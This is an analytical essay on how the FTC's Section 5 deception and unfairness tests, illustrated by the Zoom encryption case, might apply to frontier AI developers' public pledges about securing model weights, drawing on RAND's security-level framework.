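# FTC enforcement of corporate data-security promises as a model for AI developers' security claims

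## The FTC, its two legal tests and the problem of model weights

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is a US government agency that protects consumers and promotes competition. Since 2002, its consumer protection cases have also covered data security. The FTC acts against companies that promised to protect customers' data and failed to, and against some companies whose security was weak, regardless of what they had promised. Most of these cases end in a consent order, a binding settlement that sets duties for the company, usually for twenty years.

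Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, also make security promises. Many concern model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model, and thieves working for governments are the hardest to stop. Whether the FTC could hold a developer to such a promise depends first on what the law lets the agency do.

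### Section 5 and the gap it fills

Section 5 of the FTC Act (*Title 15—Commerce and Trade § 45*, 2018) outlaws "unfair or deceptive acts or practices in or affecting commerce". The original 1914 version banned only unfair methods of competition, and Congress added the words about acts and practices in 1938. According to the FTC's (1980) policy statement on unfairness, Congress kept the wording general because it thought any list of forbidden practices would soon go out of date or leave loopholes. It left the FTC to work out the meaning case by case, subject to review by the courts. The FTC's authority under this section covers software companies, but not banks, federal credit unions, airlines or common carriers such as telephone networks.

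*"Reasonable" Cybersecurity in Forty-Seven Cases* (2024), a study by the DFRLab at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, examines how the FTC came to apply those words to computer security. The United States has no general federal law on the security of consumer data. Health care and finance have their own statutes, many states have privacy laws, and the securities regulator makes listed companies disclose serious incidents. For the remaining consumer data and products, the main federal protection is Section 5, since a false promise about security misleads a customer much as a false promise about a mattress does. Congress never gave the FTC a general power to set security standards, so the agency can act only on what companies tell consumers and how their security practices affect consumers.

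### Deception

In a 1983 letter to Congress, the FTC (1983) drew its past decisions together into a test with three elements.

The FTC must show a representation, omission or practice that is likely to mislead, but it does not have to show that anyone was actually misled. It takes the meaning of an express claim from the claim itself. For an implied claim, it looks at the whole document, including how its phrases relate to each other, and sometimes needs outside evidence of how people read it. An omission counts when the missing qualification makes the rest misleading. If a headline is false, accurate small print does not necessarily correct it.

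The FTC then asks how a reasonable consumer would understand the claim. A baker who sells "Danish pastry" is not liable just because a few customers think it comes from Denmark. But if a claim has two reasonable readings and one of them is false, the seller is liable for the false one. When a company aims a claim at a particular group, the FTC asks how a reasonable member of that group would understand it, so it would judge a drug advertisement written for doctors by what doctors know. Exaggeration that nobody takes seriously usually doesn't count as deception. Neither does honest opinion, unless the audience would reasonably infer a factual claim from it.

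Finally, the claim must be material, meaning likely to affect a consumer's choice or conduct regarding a product. The FTC presumes that express claims are material, reasoning that a business would not otherwise make them. It generally treats claims about safety or a product's central characteristics the same way. Where no presumption applies, it may need proof: a higher price for the product with the advertised feature, a reliable survey, or credible testimony. The FTC does not have to prove injury separately, because it counts it as injury if consumers would have chosen differently.

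### Unfairness

A company that promised nothing can still break Section 5 if its conduct is unfair. From 1964 the FTC judged unfairness by whether a practice injured consumers, whether it offended public policy, and whether it was unethical. An FTC official said in a 2003 speech that the agency had misused the public policy factor in the 1970s to legislate on its own, which alarmed Congress. The FTC responded with its 1980 policy statement, which made consumer injury the main test and dropped unethical conduct as an independent ground. In 1994 Congress wrote a version of the injury test into the statute.

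Under the 1994 text, the FTC may call a practice unfair only if it "causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers", if consumers cannot reasonably avoid that injury, and if benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it. Each part has a gloss in the 1980 statement:

- **Substantial injury** usually means lost money, though unwarranted risks to health and safety can qualify. "Trivial or merely speculative harms" do not. A footnote softens this: a small harm to a large number of people may be enough, and so may a significant risk of concrete harm.
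- **Reasonable avoidance** is about practical choices. The FTC conceded that consumers could in theory hire experts to test every product, but thought this too expensive to expect of them. In security cases this part is rarely hard, because hardly any customer can inspect a company's servers.
- **Countervailing benefits** include lower prices, and the FTC also weighs what a remedy would cost society in paperwork and lost innovation.

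The 1994 text also restricts the old public policy factor. The FTC may treat established public policy as evidence, but it may not make policy the primary basis for finding a practice unfair.

According to the 2003 speech, the FTC then overcorrected and almost entirely avoided using its unfairness authority in the 1990s before taking it up again. That probably helps explain why its first security cases relied on deception alone.

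### From investigation to penalty

According to the FTC's overview of its powers (FTC, 2025), its investigations are generally non-public. Staff can send a civil investigative demand, a civil subpoena that compels documents, testimony or written answers. A company that objects can petition to limit or quash the demand, and the full Commission decides. If the company still refuses to comply, the FTC has to ask a federal court to enforce the demand.

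The commissioners can issue a complaint when they have "reason to believe" that a company has broken the law, and a case would serve the public interest. A complaint is an accusation, and the standard for issuing one is low. A company that prefers to settle signs a consent agreement, normally without admitting liability, and gives up its right to take the matter to court. The FTC puts the proposed order out for public comment, usually for thirty days, and then decides whether to make it final.

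A company that contests an FTC complaint gets a trial before an administrative law judge, with FTC staff as prosecutors. Either side can appeal to the full Commission, which also issued the complaint. After that, only the company can go to a federal court of appeals. The FTC can also skip its own tribunal and ask a federal court for an injunction.

A case under either test usually ends in an order and, at least at first, no fine, because Section 5 attaches no civil penalty to an ordinary first violation. Money for consumers has also become harder to get. *FTC Privacy Enforcement in 2026 and Beyond*, by the privacy lawyers Freeman and Bowling (2026), points to the Supreme Court's ruling in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC*, which stopped the agency from using its injunction power to recover money. The agency can still seek redress after winning an administrative case, but only by showing that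 a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent.

A company faces fines for breaking a security promise only after the FTC has obtained a final order against it, by settlement or by winning the case, and the company has then violated that order. Each violation carries a civil penalty, and each day of a continuing failure counts separately. The statute's base figure is $10,000, which the FTC adjusts every year for inflation. A federal court sets the amount, and even at the base figure, a single failure that lasted a year could cost $3.65 million.

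### Forty-seven cases

The DFRLab study provides the most useful count for understanding the overall pattern of FTC data security enforcement. It started with the 306 consumer protection cases tagged "privacy and security" in the FTC's online library. It kept those that involved a vulnerability in an information system or an outsider's break-in to one, and that rested on Section 5 alone, without a specialized statute such as the children's privacy law. That left 47 cases from 2002 to 2024. Other counts are higher. Freeman and Bowling, for example, cite the FTC's own February 2026 figure of more than 90 data security actions.

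The earliest of the 47 complaints were all deception cases. Unfairness cases followed a few years later, and over roughly the past decade the FTC has begun to charge companies with both at once. In 44 of the complaints, the dispute is whether security was "reasonable". The other three concern a specific false statement about a security practice, such as the video-call company Zoom's claims about its encryption.

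The faults in the 44 complaints are mostly basic. Twenty complaints cite customer data stored without encryption, and seventeen cite a failure to deal with well-known or foreseeable weaknesses. Fourteen cite poor control or monitoring of network access, and twelve cite a lack of staff training. The FTC often adds that experts had warned about the flaw for years, or that a free or cheap fix existed.

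The researchers' first condition excluded physical theft and insider threats, both serious routes to model weights. The 47 cases are therefore a good guide to how the FTC treats hacking and leaky software, but a poor one to how it would treat a case involving a bribed engineer.

### What a thief gets from model weights

RAND (2024), a nonprofit research organization, described the problem in *Securing AI Model Weights* after interviewing more than 30 specialists from government, the security industry and AI companies. Training a frontier model takes enormous computing power, huge quantities of data and hard-won technique, and the weights are the result. RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, against an estimated running cost of less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words). These figures are for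 older models, but the gap between training and running costs is why someone would steal the weights.

A thief who has the weights needs only the computing power to run the model and its architecture, the structure that the weights fill. The architecture is harder to keep secret than the weights, and a thief might infer it from them anyway. The thief can then use the model without monitoring or restrictions, and the developer cannot recall the copy. RAND counted one frontier model, arguably two, that had already leaked irreversibly.

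Model weights are easier to defend because they run to terabytes, which take time and bandwidth to move, and because most people who work with a model never need to read the raw files. But RAND listed 38 ways to get at them, including unpatched software, stolen passwords, extortion, planted job candidates and armed break-ins, and a developer that closes one route is still exposed to the others.

RAND then defined five security levels (SL1 to SL5) by the attacker each should stop. The levels are cumulative, and the measures below are a small sample.

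| Level | Attacker | Some of what the level adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and untargeted attacks | Multifactor login, basic staff training |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or opportunistic effort | Weights kept on servers only, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Insider-threat program, two independent layers of security |
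| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four layers |
| SL5 | The few top-priority operations of the most capable states | Weights on an isolated network, eight layers |

RAND defines SL5, its highest security level, more cautiously than the others. A system at SL1 to SL4 "can likely thwart" its attackers, while an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most" of them. In 2024 RAND judged that no one could yet achieve SL5 and that reaching it would probably require help from the national security community.

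### Why state attackers are the hardest

Money is a smaller part of the answer than one might think. A state actor has usually already paid for its zero-days (software flaws that the vendor does not know about), infrastructure and trained staff, and it can reuse them against other targets, so one more operation costs little. States can also do things that criminals mostly cannot. RAND found eight attack routes that were probably out of reach for attackers up to SL3 but open to at least some state operations. Evidence is also thin, since the national security experts RAND interviewed thought that the vast majority of the most heavily resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. The experts disagreed most at this end of the scale. Some thought SL3 measures would hold off every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation.

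Later work has specified SL5 in more detail but has not achieved it. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, by Sella Nevo, who co-wrote the RAND report, proposed a national effort to reach it. In March 2026 a nonprofit task force published a first draft of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), with contributions from security staff at Anthropic and OpenAI. The draft describes the attacker as the equivalent of 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art, working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion. Its proposed defenses include a network with no outside connections and a physical cap on the bandwidth out of the rooms that hold the weights. The task force wants developers to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029. The draft leaves open whether a private company can vet its own staff well enough or whether the government would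 have to step in.

RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (July 2026) also extended the framework to the know-how behind the models. It describes 44 attack routes and a separate set of five levels. The know-how is held in code, documents and people's heads, and some of it can leak in a short conversation, so a developer could secure its weights perfectly and still lose much of what makes them valuable.

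Most of the faults in the FTC's complaints, such as missing encryption, weak passwords, old software and untrained staff, belong in the first two rows of RAND's table. The FTC has spent two decades on failures that experts had long warned about and that companies could often fix cheaply. By contrast, top-level weight security has no finished standard and no cheap fix, and the stolen weights are the company's own property and contain no customer names. These differences raise the question of whether a system built for customer records can police claims about weights.

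## When a false security claim is deceptive: the Zoom case

The FTC's case against Zoom, the video-call company, shows how the deception test applies to a technical claim. The FTC published its complaint and a proposed settlement in November 2020 and made the settlement order final in January 2021. Zoom had told customers that it protected meetings with end-to-end encryption and 256-bit keys, but its ordinary meetings had neither.

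### What Zoom said and what it did

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key, a long secret number, can read it. Ordinary websites use transport encryption, which protects data on its way to the company's server, where the company can read it. In end-to-end encryption, according to the cryptography blog post *Does Zoom use end-to-end encryption* (2020), each user's device keeps its own keys and sends only encrypted data through the service. The company cannot read that data, so neither a hacker on its servers nor a government with a legal order can get the contents from the company.

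Zoom had claimed to offer end-to-end encryption since at least June 2016, according to the FTC's *Complaint*. Users who moved the cursor over a green padlock in the app saw a message that their connection was end-to-end encrypted. Zoom promised the feature for "all meetings" on its website and cited it in guides for health care providers as a way to comply with medical privacy rules. Its staff repeated the claim to customers who wrote in to ask. Zoom had also advertised 256-bit keys since 2015. Longer keys are harder to guess because they have more possible values.

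Zoom's own servers, some of them in China, kept the keys to customers' meetings, except when customers hosted meetings on their own machines. Zoom did use AES, a respected cipher, but with a 128-bit key and in ECB mode. ECB encrypts each block of data separately, so identical blocks look identical after encryption and patterns in the data remain visible. In a well-known demonstration, a picture of a penguin encrypted this way still shows the penguin's outline. Zoom had also said that it stored recordings encrypted once meetings ended, but it first kept them unencrypted for up to 60 days.

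Journalists and academics showed that Zoom's encryption claims were false. In March 2020 The Intercept (2020) asked Zoom whether its video meetings were end-to-end encrypted, and a spokesperson replied that this was not currently possible. Three days later, Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, published *Move Fast and Roll Your Own Crypto* (2020). Its researchers recorded the traffic from their own Zoom calls, found a 128-bit key in the app's memory, and used it to decrypt the video and audio. In one test call between the United States and Canada, a server apparently in Beijing sent the key to a participant. The researchers warned that Chinese authorities might be able to make Zoom hand over such keys, and that the design made Zoom a clear target for well-resourced state attackers.

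### Applying the test

Zoom's claims were express, so the FTC could compare them directly with the system. Zoom's reasons for not having end-to-end encryption made no difference, because a company can leave out a feature it finds too difficult but can't then advertise it. Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, told The Intercept that group video is hard to encrypt end to end because the server normally needs to detect who is talking to decide whose picture to send in high resolution. Apple had nonetheless managed it with FaceTime.

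Zoom's best defense was its spokesperson's explanation that "end to end" referred to the connection between Zoom "end points", apparently counting Zoom's own servers as end points. Under the FTC's deception policy, a seller's private definition is no defense if customers would reasonably understand the claim differently. Zoom had also contradicted that definition in a January 2019 white paper, where it told customers that only participants with the key could decrypt a meeting. In April 2020, its chief product officer conceded that Zoom had not been using the term in its commonly accepted sense. When investors sued, Zoom again argued that the term could have different meanings. According to the law firm Proskauer's *Securities Litigation*, the court refused to dismiss the case on that ground, relying on Zoom's admission that it had used the term incorrectly.

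It was enough that a reasonable customer would take Zoom's claim to mean that nobody outside the meeting, including Zoom, could listen in. The customer did not need to know what ECB mode was. About 88% of Zoom's 600,000 paying customers in July 2019 were businesses with ten or fewer employees. Rohit Chopra (2020), then an FTC commissioner, pointed out in a *Dissenting Statement* that small businesses often have no security staff and rely on what sellers tell them.

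The FTC presumes that express claims are material, but here it also had evidence from Zoom's own marketing. In a 2017 blog post, Zoom described its "end-to-end AES 256 bit encryption" as important to business customers and one reason for its growth, so it could hardly argue later that customers did not care about the feature.

Zoom said it had never meant to deceive anyone. The FTC reproduced that denial in its complaint and did not dispute it, because deception does not require intent. The investors, by contrast, had to allege that Zoom's statements were false, that the company had the necessary state of mind, and that the falsehood had cost them money. Intent can still help the FTC when a claim is implied. In *Novartis v. FTC*, a case about advertisements for Doan's pills, a federal appeals court noted that the FTC presumes an implied claim is material if the seller intended to make it.

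The FTC also did not allege that anyone had listened to a customer's meeting, since deception needs no proof of injury. It charged Zoom with misstating its key length even though the shorter key was still strong. The National Security Agency allows 128-bit AES for "SECRET" material and requires 256-bit keys for "TOP SECRET". ECB mode was a worse mistake, but even *Zoom Cryptography and Authentication Problems* (2020), a scathing post on a Columbia University computer science site, expressed doubt that anyone except a major signals intelligence agency could exploit it. Probably very few customers lost anything because of the shorter key, but the claim about its length was still deceptive.

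The case also included deception by omission. In July 2018 Zoom sent Mac users an update that it described as "minor bug fixes". The update installed a hidden web server that bypassed a warning in Apple's Safari browser, so that one click on a link could put a user into a meeting with the camera on. The server stayed on the computer after the user deleted Zoom and could reinstall the app. It affected more than 3.8 million US consumers. The privacy group EPIC complained to the FTC about Zoom in July 2019, warning of remote surveillance and unwanted video calls, as it recalled in *FTC Fails to Address Privacy in Settlement with Zoom* (2020). The FTC charged that bypassing the Safari warning was unfair and that failing to tell users about it was deceptive.

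### The order and the dissents

Zoom settled without admitting or denying the allegations. Under the FTC's *Decision and Order*, it must not misrepresent its security features, must run a security program, and must have an outside assessor review that program every two years for twenty years. Zoom paid nothing. A future violation could cost it up to $43,280, according to GigaLaw's *Zoom Agrees to New Security Program in Settlement with FTC* (2020). The FTC acknowledged that Zoom had already stopped most of the practices in the complaint by the time of the settlement. Zoom had also begun to roll out real end-to-end encryption after the press exposed the false claim, according to MediaPost's *FTC Finalizes Zoom Settlement, Despite Acting Chair's Dissent*.

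Two of the five commissioners voted against the settlement. Chopra objected that customers who had signed long contracts because of the false claims got no refund and no way out. Zoom did not have to tell them the claims had been false. He thought deception had helped Zoom win its market, and that the FTC could have sought money in the settlement or worked with states that can fine a company for the same conduct. New York's attorney general had already reached an agreement with Zoom in May 2020, and in Chopra's view the FTC's terms added mainly monitoring and paperwork. He noted that Zoom had not told its investors about the FTC's inquiry, which suggested to him that the company did not expect it to matter much. Rebecca Kelly Slaughter (2020) argued in her own *Dissenting Statement* that leaving paying customers without redress or notice made the case a weaker deterrent.

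Simons, Phillips and Wilson (2020) replied in their *Majority Statement* that stronger terms would probably have required long litigation, and that a court was unlikely to grant them on these facts. Many users paid nothing or paid by the month, and the majority wanted protections in place quickly. It saw no need for individual notices because the press had covered the story widely.

The majority's argument about notice is weak. As Chopra pointed out, other companies had built Zoom's technology into products under their own brands, and people who used those products may not have known that the news applied to them. The majority had a stronger argument about refunds. The FTC can win a deception case without proving intent, but the stricter test for redress depends on dishonesty or fraud. Zoom denied any intent to deceive, so demanding refunds would have meant a dispute over intent.

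The FTC received 12 public comments on the settlement and then approved it by three votes to two. Slaughter (2021), dissenting again, said that the overwhelming majority of the comments had been critical and that the FTC had not changed a word of the order in response.

By then the Justice Department had charged a Zoom employee in China with helping the Chinese government monitor and censor users, including people in the United States. Both dissenters thought this strengthened the case for a tougher order. Wilson's *Statement* (2021) answered that the order already limited staff access to user data and required Zoom to monitor its networks for unusual activity. Wilson was willing to enforce Zoom's encryption promises, but she said that dealing with Chinese surveillance was not the FTC's comparative advantage and that the CIA and the Departments of State, Commerce and Homeland Security had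 the resources and authority to do it.

### Vague promises

The FTC's complaint also quotes more general claims, such as that Zoom "takes security seriously" and gives privacy and security the highest priority. It lists eight weaknesses in Zoom's internal security. For example, Zoom had not protected remote access to its network with multifactor login, and it was a year or more behind in patching some of its software. The FTC did not use these weaknesses to charge that Zoom had failed to take security seriously. Its three charges about encryption all concern statements about particular features.

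The likely reason is that slogans of this kind come close to puffery. The US advertisers' trade association (ANA, 2024) describes puffery as obvious hyperbole and other claims that nobody can measure. Advertisers don't need evidence for such claims. Context can turn the same words into a factual claim, but the FTC would have to argue that it had, and Zoom had made other claims that were easier to challenge.

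Promises of "reasonable" or "industry-standard" security are more precise than a slogan but less precise than a technical specification. They are factual enough to enforce, and most of the cases in the DFRLab's count depend on whether security was reasonable. But the FTC first has to establish what reasonable security would have been. Its order against Zoom suggests how it judges this, since it requires each safeguard to reflect how much information is at risk, how sensitive it is, and how likely the harm is. What counts as reasonable therefore differs from company to company, and the evidence is mostly expert opinion and comparison with other firms, which the company can dispute. That is probably why the FTC so often cites old warnings and cheap fixes.

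A claim that security is "industry-standard" is easier to test when a published standard exists. Zoom described its encryption this way, and Citizen Lab could compare it with a published standard for streaming media, which recommends settings other than the ECB mode Zoom used. The strongest level of protection for model weights has only a draft standard so far, so the FTC would have much less to test that claim against.

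### Claims that a company has not tested

A claim can be deceptive even if the FTC cannot show that it is false. Under the substantiation rule, a company must have a reasonable basis for an objective claim when it makes the claim. In a policy statement attached to a 1984 decision, the FTC explained that a company that states a fact about a product implies that it has grounds for the statement, and that customers would rely on the statement less if they knew it had none. A company that guesses correctly has still broken Section 5. In practice, the FTC often leaves such a company alone if later evidence proves the claim true, but it does not promise to.

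How much evidence a company needs depends on what it said. If it says "tests prove" something, it must have those tests. Otherwise, the FTC considers the type of claim and product, the consequences if the claim is false, the benefits if it is true, the cost of gathering evidence, and how much evidence experts in the field think is reasonable.

A company might say that its network can withstand criminal hackers without ever having hired anyone to test it by trying to break in. The FTC could ask for the company's evidence in a private letter, or compel it with a civil investigative demand, and the company would have little to send. The FTC would not have to find a vulnerability or wait for a criminal to find one. The company would also struggle to argue that testing is an unusual burden, because the FTC's order requires Zoom to run such a test at least once a year.

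The FTC did not need the substantiation rule in the Zoom case because it could show that the encryption claims were false. Proving falsity also lets the FTC use evidence that came to light at any time, whereas a substantiation case depends mainly on what the company knew before it made the claim.

### Which claims suit the test

The deception test works best on statements about how a specific mechanism works today, such as who holds a key or whether staff need a second login factor. A technical test or a document can usually show whether such statements are true.

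Discovering that a security claim is false can be much harder. Citizen Lab could check Zoom's encryption because the app ran on the researchers' own computers, but the false claim still went uncorrected for almost four years. Nobody could have discovered the unencrypted recordings by joining a call, so the FTC probably learned about them from Zoom itself. Most claims about the protection of model weights are similarly hard for outsiders to check, because the weights are on the developer's servers and customers see only the model's output.

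The test works much less well on claims about results. In its 2015 blog post, Zoom also said that its encryption made it "impossible" for a hacker to get anything but garbled data. The FTC quoted the sentence but based its charge on the false statement about key length. To prove the claim about hackers false, the FTC would have had to show that a hacker could get readable data.

A company's claim that it can keep out state attackers raises the same problem in a harder form. If the company claims only to stop most of them, even a successful theft would not prove the claim false. The FTC would do better to ask whether the claim was substantiated, which means asking what testing the company had done before making it. But whether that testing was adequate depends partly on how much experts consider enough, and RAND's specialists could not agree on whether any defense would be enough. A frontier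 developer could also avoid much of the difficulty by saying only that it is working toward such protection.

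## Whether AI developers' security pledges count as consumer claims

Zoom advertised its encryption to people who were choosing a video service, whereas frontier developers mostly describe how they protect their weights in long policy documents that few customers open. A false statement in such a document is deceptive under Section 5 only if it would mislead reasonable consumers about something likely to affect their choices, and that depends on what the developer wrote and for whom.

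### What the developers have written

Anthropic makes most of its security pledges (public statements about how it protects or will protect its model weights) in three series of documents. Its Responsible Scaling Policy sets general rules, and Anthropic (2026) lists eight versions of it between September 2023 and May 2026. Its Risk Reports describe current safeguards, and its Frontier Safety Roadmap lists goals. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* dates from May 2026, and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) dates from April.

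The pledges in these documents are of four kinds:

| Kind of pledge | Example | When it would be deceptive |
|---|---|---|
| Present fact | OpenAI encrypts weights both in storage and in transit | The encryption is missing, or has gaps that OpenAI left out |
| Level attained | OpenAI has certification under ISO 27001, an international standard for managing security | The certificate has lapsed, or does not cover what customers would expect |
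| Promise | Anthropic will keep its protections at least as rigorous as they are today | Anthropic breaks the promise while it still stands, or never meant to keep it |
| Aspiration | Anthropic aims to complete most of a list of security improvements by July 2027 | Anthropic is not really trying |

Statements of present fact most closely resemble Zoom's claims about its keys. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic listed ten controls as already in place. They include limits on how fast data can leave sensitive systems, a requirement that a second employee approve access to weights, and hourly re-authentication for the most powerful cloud accounts. FTC staff could check each control against settings and access logs.

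Redactions complicate this. In February, Anthropic noted beside the second-employee rule that it had removed some content for public safety. In the August 2026 edition, it withheld caveats on six of the ten controls without identifying the six, according to the security blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic has a good reason to redact, since thieves can read its reports too, but leaving out a qualification can still make a claim deceptive. Readers of the August report know that most of the controls have caveats, but can't tell whether a caveat concerns one test machine or a whole data center. If it concerned a data center, a general notice about redactions probably wouldn't keep the claim from being deceptive.

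OpenAI's wording has different weaknesses. The company describes its measures for "unreleased" weights. This presumably means weights it has not published for download, but a customer could take the word to exclude every model already on sale. OpenAI also writes that it "may" monitor and log grants of access to model parameters, which would be true even if it never did.

Clear claims to have reached a level of security are harder to find. Under its May 2025 policy, Anthropic had to assess its defenses before deploying a model that needed its stronger tier of safeguards, AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). It would deploy the model if it found the weights highly protected against non-state thieves. Deployment therefore implied that Anthropic believed it had reached that level of protection. In the February 2026 report, Anthropic wrote only that ASL-3 safeguards "aim to be" that strong.

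Google DeepMind recommends a security level for models that reach certain dangerous capabilities. According to the newsletter article *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, it raised the recommended level for misuse risks in April to "Security Level 2+", which is RAND's Security Level 2 plus defenses against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups. But Google can accept a lower level if it judges its security adequate, for example because it matches what other developers apply to similar models. A customer therefore can't infer from the framework alone that Google has reached its recommended level.

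Anthropic promises to be rigorous in the future but writes that it "cannot assure a specific level of effectiveness" against later attackers. Its roadmap goals are "subject to change", and it has changed some of them. In May 2026 it moved the deadline for designing a highly secure research environment from May to September. In October it reported that it had built prototypes of isolated systems but had not focused on the corresponding physical security. It disclosed both changes publicly, which makes it hard to accuse Anthropic of deceiving anyone about them.

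### Attackers the pledges leave out

In its February report, Anthropic explicitly excluded from ASL-3's scope "state-sponsored programs that specifically target us", about ten non-state groups with state-level resources or backing, and sophisticated insiders. It explained that defending against such attackers would take "security investments beyond what we've currently achieved". According to the August blog post, the later report keeps the exclusions for insiders and for states with novel attacks, and Anthropic added that no frontier developer currently meets the standard needed to defend against them.

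The insider exclusion covers more people than the word "sophisticated" suggests, because Anthropic defines the group by access. It includes anyone with persistent access to systems that process weights, and anyone who can request temporary access to them, so a disgruntled engineer with no training as a spy could qualify. Until May 2025, Anthropic explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". It widened the exclusion the same month it released Claude Opus 4, its first model with ASL-3 protections, as described in Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025).

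If a foreign intelligence service stole Claude's weights in an operation aimed at Anthropic, the theft would not make the ASL-3 claim false, because that claim excludes such attacks. The FTC would need some other statement, or proof that the defenses were also too weak for the attackers Anthropic does claim to stop. But the exclusion protects Anthropic only where customers would see it, and it starts on page 100 of a 104-page report. Under the FTC's rule on small print, it would do little to protect Anthropic if a sales page simply called the weights secure.

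OpenAI's framework lists no attackers that its security isn't meant to stop. OpenAI writes that its approach "ensures" that it can advance AI while maintaining the confidentiality of its critical assets, which include model weights. If a state stole the weights, the FTC could argue that OpenAI had promised a result without qualification. OpenAI would answer that nobody reads a general sentence about layered controls as a guarantee against every spy agency, and it would probably be right about readers who know the field. It is less clear whether a small business with no security staff would read the sentence that way.

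The critical post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* asked OpenAI to specify which attackers it plans to withstand, citing Anthropic's policy as the example to follow. Deception law gives a company some reason to do so, because explicitly excluding certain attackers from a security promise is a good defense against a deception claim. But the law gives the company no reason to stop those attackers, and a developer that finds a promise too hard to keep can narrow it before breaking it.

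### One claim through the test

In the version of its policy that first applied ASL-3, Anthropic said it meant to be highly protected against attackers including criminal hackers, terrorist organizations and "corporate espionage teams". The public post *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* pointed out that this last group includes any such teams at Google, Microsoft and Amazon. Anthropic sells Claude through all three companies' clouds. The post concluded that Anthropic's claim to meet the standard was probably untrue, because Anthropic relies on outside companies for its computing.

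Suppose Anthropic repeated the claim today, in the present tense and with the same list of attackers, and the FTC took up the complaint.

The first element of deception is a representation likely to mislead, and this claim would be an express representation. "Highly protected" and "most attackers" are vague, but the list makes them more specific. Whether the claim is false depends on what it covers. Anthropic could say that it guards against a cloud worker who can touch the machines but has no authorized access to the weights, and that it checked its partners' controls. That promise is much narrower than protection against organized theft by the company that owns the building. The FTC could also ask what Anthropic had tested before making the claim.

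The next question is how a reasonable consumer would read the claim. Few customers would think of Amazon's own staff when they read about corporate spies. A security specialist might, and would also know how difficult it is to protect data from someone who controls the hardware. If the claim was aimed at specialists, that knowledge helps Anthropic. But a specialist might also read an unqualified list literally and assume that Anthropic had solved the problem. Anthropic would be liable if that reading was reasonable and false.

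The FTC then has to show that the claim is material. It presumes that express claims are material, and Anthropic would try to rebut that presumption by showing that customers choose a model for its ability and price. Zoom could not make that argument because of its own marketing. For a pledge about model weights, materiality and the identity of the audience are the most uncertain points.

### Consumers, policymakers or investors

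The developers can argue from their stated purposes that these documents are meant for regulators, competitors and employees rather than consumers. OpenAI says its framework shows how it meets its regulatory obligations in California and the European Union. Anthropic wants its roadmap to be a "forcing function" that makes its departments cooperate, and hopes other developers will copy it. Investors may also read the documents, but securities law protects them.

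But Anthropic also writes in the roadmap that "policymakers and customers" should know where safety practices are headed. An earlier safety policy, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, listed building trust among its aims, including confidence that OpenAI was meeting its commitments. A company can address several audiences at once, and a false statement is still unacceptable when a regulator is also reading it.

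AI developers' security pledges may count as consumer claims even if almost nobody reads them. The FTC has enforced statements in privacy policies for more than twenty years, though hardly anyone reads those either. In the Zoom case, it relied on guides for health care providers and a technical white paper, neither of which was a mass-market advertisement.

Businesses are the customers most likely to read a developer's security documents, and the FTC protects them too, as it did in the Zoom case. The FTC's argument is strongest for a small software company that builds a product on Claude or ChatGPT and has to rely on what the developer publishes. The agency has less reason to step in for a large bank, which can demand audit reports and write security terms into its contract. A monthly chatbot subscriber is plainly a consumer, but is unlikely to have seen the pledge unless the developer or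 the press repeated it somewhere more prominent.

The FTC would probably succeed in arguing that a pledge in sales material or on a customer security page was addressed to customers. For a statement that appears only in the appendix of a risk report, the agency would want evidence that customers used it.

### Whether weight security affects a purchase

If someone steals an AI developer's model weights, its customers can usually carry on as before, because the model still works as well and their files are not in it. The theft might even lower prices if a competitor starts selling a copy. A developer could fairly say that customers worry about the security of their own data, which is separate from the security of the model weights.

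In practice, the systems that protect model weights and customer data overlap. OpenAI writes that one security program protects its model weights, training data and customer data, and the controls it lists for weights include multifactor login and staff screening. If OpenAI falsely claimed that everyone with access to the weights used multifactor login, customers could reasonably suspect that the same people accessed customer data without it. The FTC's argument is therefore strong for shared controls and weaker for controls that protect only weights, such as a cap on how fast terabytes of data can leave a network.

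The FTC would have to prove the overlap. A breach can reach one part of a developer's systems without the others, as an incident in April 2026 shows. According to the August blog post, contractors at data-labeling vendors got an access key that could reach an unreleased Anthropic model, Mythos Preview, for about two weeks. The incident exposed neither weights nor customer data.

Some customers have a more direct stake. In its February inventory, Anthropic lists models that it or its customers have fine-tuned, meaning trained further for a particular purpose. A business may have put confidential examples and considerable work into such a model. A thief who copied the weights would take something the customer helped make, and might recover some of the confidential material.

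Customers may also have moral reasons to prefer a developer that seems less likely to let a dangerous model fall into the wrong hands. The law does not require a customer's reason to be selfish, and the FTC polices false "Made in USA" labels even when the product works just as well. But the FTC would need a survey, sales records or the developer's own marketing to show that more than a handful of customers care about the security of model weights for this reason. That evidence is easier to find when a developer markets itself as the safe choice.

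Materiality is probably the weakest part of a case about model weights alone. The FTC could improve its chances by challenging a false statement about a control that also protects customers, which would make the case much more like those it already knows how to win.

### Safety frameworks as commercial speech

The First Amendment allows the government to ban misleading commercial speech, but it gives political and scientific speech much stronger protection, which can cover even misleading statements. A developer would argue that a safety framework contributes to public debate.

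The Supreme Court considered a similar mixture in *Bolger v. Youngs Drug Products* (1983), a case about a condom manufacturer's pamphlets on venereal disease. The pamphlets were advertisements, they referred to a specific product, and the company had an economic motive for distributing them. The Court found that none of these facts was enough alone, but together they made the pamphlets commercial speech, even though the pamphlets discussed a matter of public importance.

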